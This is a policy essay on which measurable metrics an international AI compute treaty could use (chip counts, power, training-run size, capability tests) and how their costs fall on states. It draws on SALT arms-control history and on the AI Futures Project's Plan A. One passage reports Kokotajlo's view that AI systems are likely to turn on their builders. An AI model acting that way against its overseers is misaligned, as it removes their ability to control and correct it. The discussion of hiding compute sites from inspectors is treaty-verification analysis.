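The easiest metrics to verify often burden states unequally, but so do most of those that are hard to verify. Outsiders can count chips and data centers more reliably than they can judge a model's abilities, and a few states hold most of the chips. How much each state gives up also depends on where negotiators set the limit and which baseline they use.

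The argument that measurability and even-handedness conflict has four steps:

1. States that distrust each other will accept only limits that outsiders can check.
2. Outsiders can check mainly physical things, such as chips, buildings and electric power.
3. States hold those things very unequally.
4. So the limits that states can agree on will cost some of them much more than others.

The claims about verification and unequal holdings are roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

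### What distrustful states will accept

Governments sometimes sign limits they can't check. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then ran a secret biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. A ban with the same terms for everyone can be very uneven if nobody can check it, because it restricts only the states that comply. So replacing a chip count with a metric that sounds fairer but that inspectors can't measure wouldn't necessarily make a treaty more even-handed.

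*The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress, found that verification had become a key influence on the content of nuclear agreements and on whether the Senate would approve them. It added that specialists avoid the word "verifiability" because it suggests certainty. They ask whether verification is adequate, and rate their confidence from high to very low.

The answer depends partly on how low the limit is. Lowenthal pointed out that as both sides reduce their forces, a smaller number of hidden weapons could upset the balance. The same would apply to chips. If Leader, the richest of the three invented states, hid 100,000 chips today, they would equal 1 percent of its stock. If a treaty held Leader to Challenger's 1.25 million, they would equal 8 percent of the limit. A low common ceiling would narrow the gap between states, but it would also need better inspections.

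### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: finding hidden computing sites, tracking new chips, and making sure known sites obey the rules. They think tracking new chips is feasible because few companies are involved. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and typically has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

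These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their analysis also omits legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, so verification would probably be harder in practice.

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, while aircraft need access to its airspace and inspectors need its utilities' help to read electricity records. The methods that need the least cooperation work best on the largest sites, many of which are American. To keep every site below 10,000 chips, Leader would have to spread its chips over more than 1,000 buildings, while Importer would need only six. Satellite checks alone would therefore make large-scale cheating much harder for Leader than for Importer.

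Inspectors can learn much more if a state lets them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and examine their research projects. These inspectors could check compliance with rules about particular kinds of research, which satellites can't detect. Whether a metric is measurable therefore depends partly on how much access a state will allow.

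### The metrics compared

The second column of the table follows Koopmanschap and Barten for hardware, and Scher and Thiergart for tests of models.

| Metric | How well outsiders can check it | Who bears most of the cost | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center power | Well above 10 megawatts, even from satellites; poorly below 1 megawatt | Under an equal cap, states with inefficient chips get less computing | Very loosely |
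| Number of chips | Well for new chips and large sites; poorly for old chips in small sites | The leader under an equal ceiling; importers pay most per chip for the registry | Loosely, because it shows capacity but not use |
| Chips per head | As for chips, plus a population count | The leader | More loosely than the number of chips |
| Size of a training run | Only with inspectors or monitoring devices in data centers | The leader at a high cap, many more developers at a low one | Loosely, and less each year |
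| Share of compute used for research | As for training runs, plus a judgment about the purpose of each job | Companies that use the largest share for research | Fairly closely for the speed of progress |
| Pretraining loss | Poorly, because inspectors need the pretrained model and a common text | Developers that rely most on pretraining | Fairly closely, but it misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | Poorly, because inspectors need the real model at full strength | The most capable developer; testing costs fall hardest on small ones | Most closely, if the tests cover dangerous abilities |

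Ease of checking conflicts more clearly with relevance to danger than with even-handedness. Metrics near the bottom of the table are generally harder to check and track danger better, but the column on costs shows no such pattern. Checking a per-head limit requires the same chip count as checking a uniform cut, but the per-head limit would cost Leader far more. Capability limits are among the hardest to check, and they still stop some developers years before others.

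Electric power is an easy metric to verify, but it can be biased in a less obvious way. Cottier and Bye's estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus imply about 3.5 kilowatts of computing equipment for each H100-equivalent, while Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for an actual H100. With the same power cap for both, a state with Nvidia chips could therefore have about 3.5 times as much computing power as one with Huawei's. China has to use the less efficient chips largely because of American export controls.

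America's lead over China is also larger in compute than in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts total American compute at ten times China's, but equates this to a lead of only one to two years. A limit on chips applies to the quantity on which the two countries differ most.

Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties in checking model tests. Inspectors have to be sure they are testing the right model, neither side should be able to steal secrets during the test, and the test has to measure something important. Secure areas inside chips could help with the first two, though current chips may not withstand attack by a determined state. They wouldn't help with deciding what to measure, which is also the issue in OpenAI and Anthropic's disagreement about pretraining loss.

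### Counting missile launchers in 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years, it froze the number of launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for long-range nuclear missiles.

Each government would check the other using its own "national technical means", mainly satellites. In the text reprinted in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), both promised not to interfere with these checks or deliberately conceal anything from them. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that negotiators had looked hard for methods that required no access to the other side's territory.

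Satellite photographs showed silos and submarines under construction, but not how many warheads each missile carried. This mattered because the United States was installing MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to different targets. Each new Minuteman III missile carried three warheads, and each Poseidon submarine missile about ten. Lowenthal says that SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor.

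The table's launcher figures come from FAS, and its bomber figures come from the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, an American briefing paper of the time. The warhead totals are commonly cited American estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| **Total launchers limited** | **1,710** | **2,358** |
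| Heavy bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |
| Warheads and bombs (not limited) | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

Both sides could add submarine launchers if they retired the same number of older ones, so their launcher totals would not rise. The Soviet Union could keep 38 percent more launchers, but the United States had more than twice as many warheads. The Soviet figures included launchers still under construction. The naval powers had also disagreed in 1921 over how to count unfinished ships.

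Measurability doesn't explain everything the agreement left out, such as bombers, which are easy to see from above. According to the briefing notes, the two sides left bombers out largely because the Soviet Union also wanted to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach its territory, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The American government refused, saying the aircraft were there to defend its allies.

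Each side also proposed limits on MIRVs that suited its own position. The United States wanted to restrict testing and deployment, which its officials considered the easiest activities to verify. American engineers had already tested MIRVs and Soviet engineers had not, so a test ban would have left the Soviet Union without reliable MIRVs. The Soviet Union proposed restricting production and deployment, which would have let it continue testing, but it refused the on-site inspections that American officials thought necessary. The test ban was easier to verify, and it favored the United States only because American tests were complete.

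### Who paid for the freeze

Although its ceiling was higher, the Soviet Union gave up more launchers. Each year it had been adding about 200 land-based missiles and building eight or nine submarines. Without an agreement, American officials expected it to have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, but the freeze allowed 62. The United States had no plans to build more launchers in that period. The briefing notes advised officials to say that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)".

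So the limit constrained the Soviet Union and hardly affected the United States, though an American reading only the two totals might have thought the opposite. According to the same notes, however, the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more land-based missiles, so it is uncertain how much it gave up.

The American advantage in warheads didn't last. Soviet missiles were larger and had more "throw weight", the total payload a missile can carry. The Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, explains that the agreement let the Soviet Union modernize its missiles and so combine this payload with accurate MIRVs. By 1982, according to Lowenthal, Soviet land-based missiles could carry about 10 million pounds and American ones about 2.2 million. One American negotiator complained in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "launchers don't kill" and that warheads do.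 Leaving warheads out had helped the United States in 1972, but the launcher freeze also preserved the large Soviet missiles that could eventually carry more of them.

An AI treaty that counted only chips could have a similar history. It would not count better training methods, and the state with the best methods at signing might no longer have the lead ten years later.

### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

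Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the agreement, objected to the lower American totals. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed the amendment 56 to 35 on 11 September 1972.

Equality was hard to vote against, but Jackson gave it several meanings in six weeks of debate. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) quotes him asking for the same number of land- and sea-based missiles on 3 August. By 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, taking throw weight into account. On 7 September he also included long-range bombers. An editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) called the Nixon administration's support for his goal an odd way to defend its own agreement.

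The United States then sought equal ceilings in the next treaty, SALT II. Officials proposed to count missile launchers and bombers together, which gave the United States about 2,200 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. They considered common ceilings of 2,500, 2,200 and 1,500. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on 2,400.

| Equal ceiling | American cut | Soviet cut |
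|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | None; could add 300 | None |
| 2,400 | None; could add 200 | 100 |
| 2,200 | None | 300 |
| 1,500 | 700 | 1,000 |

Every row has the same metric and formally equal limits, but the burden on each side changes with the level. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, doubted that Congress would pay to build up to 2,500 launchers or that the Soviet Union would cut to 2,200 on its own. Senator Henry Jackson proposed 1,760 in 1974. In a covering memorandum to *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Kissinger called this proposal one-sided because the Soviet Union would have to cut more than twice as many launchers as the United States.

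Ford's memoir, excerpted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, says the two sides still had to choose between equal numbers and a trade that would have given the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more MIRVs. They chose equal numbers, with a common limit of 1,320 on launchers equipped with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, still worried about throw weight, which equal launcher numbers did not equalize.

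SALT II also made MIRVs easier to count. As FAS explains, once a missile type had been tested with MIRVs, the parties would count every missile of that type as having them. This avoided opening the missiles, but it could count warheads that didn't exist. Lowenthal calculated the effect of a later treaty that counted each missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with. America's 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650 warheads and would count as 3,850, while the Soviet Union's SS-18s carried 2,108 and would count as 4,312. The rule would have added about 2,200 warheads to each side's count, so in this comparison a crude rule happened to be fairly even-handed. Lowenthal noted that both sides would then have a reason to install the extra warheads.

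The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in 1987, and under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a selected missile. Inspectors could have counted warheads just as easily in 1972, but the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

### Baselines and levels

Population is a counterexample from outside arms control. It is one of the easier national figures to estimate, yet a per-head limit on chips would be bitterly contested. The dispute would mostly be about whether people have an equal claim to compute and whether the leading state would accept an 81 percent cut.

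Counting people could also become harder if chip allowances depended on the count. Nigerian regions have disputed censuses since the 1960s because population affects their seats in parliament and their share of public money. Under equal shares per head, overstating Challenger's population by 2 percent would add about 180,000 chips to its allowance, more than three times Importer's whole stock.

The strongest evidence against the four-step argument is that inspectors could use the same chip registry, and count the same chips in the same buildings, to verify rules that divide the losses very differently. A common ceiling of 10 million chips takes no chips from any of the three states. A common ceiling of 1.25 million takes 87.5 percent of Leader's chips and none of Challenger's or Importer's. A uniform percentage cut takes the same share from all three, and a return to earlier holdings takes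 the largest share from whichever state has grown fastest.

Most of the unevenness comes from baselines and levels, which governments choose for political reasons, but some comes from verification. Scher and Thiergart write that export controls make compute easier to monitor because they concentrate it in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. The same controls keep other countries from getting chips. If Leader transferred 8 million chips to Challenger and Importer to satisfy a per-head rule, inspectors would have more sites to visit in states with less experience of monitoring them.

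What a limit leaves out also depends partly on what can be verified. If negotiators limit chips because they can't measure methods or secret models, whoever is ahead in either keeps that advantage. This usually favors the leading state at first, though the SALT history suggests this may not last. Adding inspections can reduce the bias, but the state with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse them.

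### Numbers as a defense against suspicion

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict quantitative rules, even crude ones, when outsiders suspect them of bias and they lack the authority to rely on their own judgment. On this view, according to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), quantitative rigor isn't a sign that a field is mature.

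One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses. A 1936 law allowed federal flood control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. The Corps had considerable freedom in estimating both until railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies attacked its figures. It then adopted more standardized calculations, largely to defend itself.

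People who know and trust each other need such rules less. Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, wrote that private and informal knowledge works best in close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal reasoning suits a wider public. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on their personal knowledge of one another when they judge research.

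An evaluator who works inside an AI company for a year may know more about its models than any test score can show. Colleagues may trust this evaluator's opinion, but officials in a rival country have little reason to. Those officials can, however, send their own inspectors to count chips. Porter's account suggests that governments would choose the chip count because they distrust each other, even if they all knew it was a poor measure of danger.

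Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry were more concerned with who produces the numbers. In *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012), they studied indicators, ranked data that simplify something complicated so people can compare countries or organizations. They argued that producing an indicator is a way of exercising power, because whoever selects the data and the weights also sets a standard for judging others, and the technical form makes this choice harder to notice and dispute. In AI metrics, such choices include the mix of tests in a capability score and the number format used to calculate H100-equivalents.

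The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The bank ended the index in 2021 after investigators found that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had changed data in the 2018 edition, which raised China from 85th to 78th place. An index with dozens of components can be adjusted slightly in many places, and a large state is better able to ask for such changes.

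### The case for crude metrics

A simple count may protect weak states because it leaves less room for this kind of pressure. Suppose a treaty allows Importer 60,000 chips and Leader accuses it of having more. Importer can open its data centers to inspectors, and if they find 50,000 chips and no sign of others, it has a strong answer. If the treaty instead banned "dangerous concentrations of compute", Importer would have to persuade Leader's officials that its chips were harmless. An ally with the same number of chips might persuade those officials more easily.

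SALT I put a number on one of its limits but not on another. The parties agreed not to increase the size of missile silos "significantly", and then agreed that this meant by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They also banned the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union wouldn't agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which didn't bind the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union replaced light missiles with the much larger SS-19, American critics called it a violation, but they couldn't prove it because the agreement had no numerical definition of "heavy".

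A fixed number cannot account for circumstances. A speaker in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* observes that experts left to themselves would apply their knowledge flexibly and make exceptions when necessary. A small state might want an exception for a hospital network or a model in its national language. But strong states would probably decide who got one, as the separate American chip deals with Saudi and Emirati companies suggest.

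Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement shows roughly how much a numerical limit can protect a country that complies with it. The agreement allowed Iran up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and up to 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at its main plant. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within these limits. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it couldn't point to a breach of either limit, and Britain, France and Germany refused to follow. The United States restored its sanctions anyway, and many large European companies left Iran.

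A numerical limit in an AI treaty might protect weak states less, because a compute cap would have to fall as training methods improved, and small states would have no vote on those changes under the MIRI draft.

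## Can a regime keep a measurable metric and still share the costs?

A treaty can keep the number of chips as its metric and still move much of the cost away from the states least able to bear it. Sharing the cost of registries and inspections takes little money and little new measurement. Narrowing the gap in computing power between states is much harder, because somebody has to decide who may use which chips for what, and the leading state has to agree.

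Most remedies keep the chip count and add something to it, such as a payment, a later deadline or a right to use another state's chips. These additions usually require a new measurement or give officials more discretion. Governments that chose a crude count because they distrust each other may dislike both.

### Paying for compliance

If a registry costs each of the three invented states $10 million a year, Leader pays $1 a chip and Importer pays $200. A common fund could cover all three registries by charging every state the same fee of about $2.65 per chip. Leader would then pay $26.5 million, Challenger $3.3 million and Importer about $133,000. At $2 an hour, the fee would buy about 80 minutes of a chip's use. The fund would need auditors to check how governments spent the money, but it could calculate the fees from the chip count the treaty already requires.

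Monitoring equipment would cost more. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that studies how AI might develop. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. According to the Carnegie Endowment's model, a one-year delay costs a data center over 5 percent of its value, so a fund that paid only for equipment would not cover the larger cost of delay.

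A deadline for license decisions would reduce the losses from delay. If regulators had to answer within 30 days instead of six months, Importer's loss on an order of 10,000 chips would fall from about $88 million to $14 million. The treaty would also need a rule for missed deadlines. If applications were then approved automatically, an understaffed office could let dangerous sales through.

### Later deadlines and exemptions

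Later deadlines, like the ten extra years the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, help a state only if the rule would affect it during the delay. Importer plans a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so postponing a ban at 10^25 FLOP would not help it this year. Postponing its duty to run a registry would save it $10 million a year and give it time to train staff. Exporters would have to keep reporting their sales in the meantime, or Importer could fill its data centers with unrecorded chips.

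A higher threshold for small states could let companies avoid their home country's limit by training abroad. Suppose the treaty bans runs above 10^25 FLOP but allows runs of up to 10^26 in states with fewer than 100,000 chips. A company from Leader could rent 29,000 of Importer's 50,000 chips and train a model there that it could not legally train at home. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know who controls each run, much as the American rule on remote access depends on who ultimately owns the customer. Importer would also have a strong reason to stop at 99,999 chips, because one more would cut its limit tenfold.

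Exemptions for small users mainly help universities, hospitals and small companies, and they reduce inspectors' work in every state. But three exempt clusters of 100 H100s each could together complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days, if their owners could link them well enough. An exemption therefore needs a rule about shared ownership and connections between clusters, as well as a limit on cluster size.

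An exemption may also need revising. The AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI, called Plan A, exempts consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that this exemption would be reconsidered if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level. Governments might then limit the number of consumer chips, require designs that can't train AI, or both.

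### Buying and selling allowances

Tradable allowances let a state exceed its share of a limit by paying another state to stay below its own. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues for market-based incentives to use computing power more efficiently, partly because the need for expensive hardware has marginalized academics and smaller companies. Such incentives could also work between states.

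Suppose a treaty keeps the world total at 11.3 million chips and divides allowances among countries by population. Leader would get allowances for 1.94 million chips, so it would have to shut down 8.06 million or buy allowances for them. Challenger would have 7.79 million spare allowances and Importer about 273,000. At $1,000 a year per allowance, roughly 6 percent of a chip's annual revenue at $2 an hour, Leader could cover all its chips for $8.06 billion a year, and no chips would have to move. Challenger would receive $7.79 billion of that and Importer $273 million, or about $5.50 for each of its people.

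The trade lets Leader pay for allowances instead of cutting its chips by 81 percent, but it also leaves Leader with eight times as many chips as Challenger, so Challenger might prefer not to sell. Importer's spare allowances would cover only 3 percent of what Leader needs, so Challenger's refusal could force Leader to shut down almost 7.8 million chips. Leader would not sign without a rule requiring states to auction their unused allowances, and someone would have to write and enforce that rule.

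Trading doesn't settle who gets the allowances initially. Plan A would cap the production of robots as well as computing power, and in its scenario a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032. At that price, permits for the 80 million robots in the American cap would be worth $16 trillion. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, predicts that the robot caps would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China has more robots than the United States, so the United States would object to allocating robot permits by present holdings, even if it had defended that rule for chips.

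### Lending a million chips

Leader could also keep its chips and let the other two states use some of them. If it lent 1 million chips in proportion to population, Challenger would get about 966,000, because it has 1,400 million of the two states' 1,450 million people. Importer would get about 34,000.

| | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 10 million | 1.25 million | 50,000 |
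| Chips in use after the loan | 9 million | 2.22 million | 84,000 |
| Change in chips in use | 10% fewer | 77% more | 69% more |
| People per chip in use | 33 | 630 | 590 |

Leader's advantage over Challenger in usable chips falls from 8:1 to about 4:1. At $2 an hour, the loan is worth $17.5 billion a year, or about $12 per person in the borrowing states. The loan does little for small states as a group, because 97 percent goes to Challenger, Leader's main rival. If the two borrowers split the loan equally, Importer would get 500,000 chips, ten times its own stock.

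The chips stay in Leader's buildings, so inspectors have no new sites to visit, but they have new things to check. Leader could lend its oldest chips, or stop the borrowers' work whenever its own customers needed the chips. The treaty should therefore specify H100-equivalent hours delivered (8.76 billion a year for a million chips), which borrowers could check by timing their own jobs. Privacy is a harder problem, because Importer's health ministry would not want Leader to read its files, while inspectors would want to know whether the ministry's chips were processing health records.

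The loan could increase the danger even though it adds no chips to the world's total. Challenger already has enough chips to break any of the proposed training caps, so the loan would mainly affect its research. By Parrack's square-root relation, Challenger's research would go about 33 percent faster if it used the borrowed chips as it uses its own, while Leader's would slow by 5 percent.

Leader could limit the loan to running finished models. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that slow connections between chips would make a data center extremely inefficient for training. But Challenger could serve its customers with the borrowed chips and use its own chips for research. If half of its 1.25 million chips now serve customers, it could double its research computing power without breaking the terms of the loan. It could also use the borrowed chips to run AI systems that do research.

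To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit research on all the chips a state uses, owned or borrowed. With a 15 percent cap on research, the three states together could use 1.7 million chips for it both before and after the loan. Leader's research chips would fall from 1.5 million to 1.35 million, while Challenger's would rise from 187,500 to 332,000, bringing a second state closer to building the most dangerous systems. The loan would also need the kind of job-by-job accounting that Larsen and Dean proposed for companies, which is much harder than counting chips.

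The United States currently restricts remote access to computing power instead of lending it. Challenger's loan would be almost 1,300 times the amount that triggers the American rule's license requirement.

### Guaranteed access

Borrowing chips leaves a country dependent on the lender. If Leader ended the loan, Challenger would lose 44 percent of the chips it was using and Importer 41 percent. Chatham House, a British think tank, advises countries that align with a superpower to put access guarantees in writing, along with the conditions for suspending them, and to keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems. A written guarantee makes a cutoff easier to challenge, but the borrower still needs another source of chips.

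The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a reserve for a similar problem. Since 2019 it has kept up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the material used to make reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan. A country that loses its usual supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve without the original supplier's approval, provided it has accepted full inspections and the agency has found no diversion of nuclear material.

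A compute bank would be harder to run than a uranium bank because chips, unlike uranium, become obsolete. It would need working data centers, regular chip replacements and a host country that neither rival controlled. But it could be fairly small. A two-year interruption in supply would leave Importer 20,000 chips short, so a bank could cover ten such states with 200,000 chips, or 2 percent of Leader's stock. A supplier that stopped selling would always claim that the buyer had broken the rules, so the bank's managers would have to decide whether that was true or the supplier had stopped for political reasons.

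Access to finished models costs less than access to chips and is enough for many uses. The supplier could still give foreign users a slower or weaker version, so those users would need to test what they received. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose other countries' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. It doesn't recommend complete self-sufficiency, which these countries couldn't achieve.

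### AI 2040: Plan A

The fullest attempt to combine such remedies is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power more widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, but calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

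The deal starts with a chip count. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains the steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, and manufacturers sell only to licensed customers.
2. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use.
3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can watch what the other is doing.

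The authors expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If investigators missed 1.5 percent in each of the invented states, Leader would have 150,000 hidden chips, Challenger about 19,000 and Importer 750. Leader's hidden chips would be three times Importer's whole stock. According to Alexander, the authors estimate that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

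Plan A then makes nearly all code and experiments in the research data centers public, while the files that make up the models stay inside. Anyone may buy computing time there and work with the same access as a company's own researchers. Customers' conversations with AI stay in separate data centers, where they remain about as private as they are today.

This would delay the point at which a falling training cap rules out small states' models. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak out under three levels of openness. The table applies them to a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls sixfold a year, in step with the leader's methods. If a share *s* of each year's progress (measured logarithmically) reaches Importer at once, the cap rules out its planned run after

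ln 10 / ((1 − *s*) × ln 6) years

| Openness | Share of progress that leaks | Time until the cap rules out Importer's run |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0% | 15 months |
| Researchers stay inside secure sites | 14% | 18 months |
| Researchers and edited reports may leave | 47% | 29 months |
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 47 months |

Full openness would give Importer more than two and a half extra years, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because some progress comes from large datasets, much of which would stay secret.

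The authors expect open research and slower progress to let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Kokotajlo said in the Lawfare interview that a few Chinese followers are "cold comfort" to a country like India. Mid-sized economies could also pool their resources, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. It also says these countries would probably need to invest much more to keep up with the frontier.

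Publishing research carries a risk that lending chips doesn't, because nobody can take back a published method. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make a limit on data centers useless. Someone from the project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The transparency plan accepts that openness would help secret projects, because it treats bad regulation as the greater concern. It would rely mainly on slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

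Plan A also lets the world's computing power keep growing, so a collapse of the deal could start a faster race than the one it had stopped. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China can destroy the data centers built since the deal began. Alexander says other countries would receive data centers on their territory as part of their reward for joining, so they could lose much of what they had gained if the two powers quarreled.

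### Terms that both capitals could accept

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A avoids the real bargaining problem. The plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman calls these "precisely the concessions most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington". A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification doesn't help if one side rejects the terms.

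The team behind the plan partly agrees. In its transparency plan, it expects leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose open research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, says the team's policies would dramatically cut AI companies' profits. It also says China would join because its present prospects are terrible, but that reason explains China's interest better than that of the US.

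Rodriguez and Cox base their case for American interest on the danger the United States faces from its own AI. They quote Kokotajlo's view that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them, and that whoever controlled superintelligence might be able to end American democracy. An American president who believed this could rationally give up a lead to avoid these dangers. A president who didn't would see no gain in exchange for the lead, and would probably prefer a bargain like Goldstein and Salib's, in which the United States gives up throttling China but shares no research.

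Friedman doubts Plan A for other reasons too. It calls for monitoring about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, but much of the necessary technology is at an early stage. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chips or the machines to make them, would demand something in return for joining. According to Friedman, Plan A itself gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

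Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. Kokotajlo has since moved a little in this direction. He told Lawfare that he partly regretted a story in which little happens before the deal with China, and that domestic regulation in the US would make such a deal more likely. The two still disagree about how much time is left. A gradual approach would take years, and Kokotajlo doesn't think the world has that long, since he expects AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028.

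### Who decides when the parties disagree

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a second criticism posted on LessWrong, argues that Plan A has detailed rules for watching computing power but almost none for deciding what to forbid. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees. Under the plan, bans would generally cover whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

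The critic replies that countries sign agreements largely to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. A state would be especially reluctant to let a rival threaten its data centers without knowing how the two would settle an argument first. The critic also suspects that any procedure acceptable to the United States would be unacceptable to China, and the other way round. The invented states show why:

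| Votes in proportion to | Leader | Challenger | Importer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 88% | 11% | Under 1% | Leader alone |
| Population | 17% | 80% | 3% | Challenger alone |
| One vote each | 33% | 33% | 33% | Any two; Importer if the others disagree |

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even a loosely structured deal much better than none. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. The critic seems right about small states in particular. The United States and China could bargain over each decision as it came up, but Importer has almost no bargaining power and could protect itself only through a procedure agreed in advance.

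Scheduled revisions of a threshold have the same problem. A technical body could estimate each year how much more efficient training had become, and lower the cap to match. Under a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP, Importer's planned run would still be legal after two years if the body estimated threefold progress a year, but not if it estimated sixfold. Published estimates include both figures. The leading companies have the best evidence, and they would benefit from a low estimate because the cap would then fall more slowly.

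A treaty could protect small states by publishing the formula in advance, limiting how far the cap could fall in a year, and letting developers finish runs they had already started. These protections would make the treaty slower to respond to a sudden advance.

The Montreal Protocol offers a voting rule for such changes. Its parties can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave heavy users great influence. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and industrialized countries. In practice they have decided by consensus, but developing countries negotiate knowing that together they could block a change.

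Under a similar rule for compute, a change would need the support of a majority of the states with many chips and a majority of the states with few. A chip importer couldn't block a change alone, but it could with enough similar states. The United States and China would probably also want their own vetoes, and more vetoes would make it harder to lower a cap in time.

### Offers from Beijing and the G7

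Governments are already offering other countries help with AI, but not a vote on a limit. On 17 June 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organization and invited all countries to join. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, contrasts this with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose summit in France was then ending. Reuters reported that the G7 leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models.

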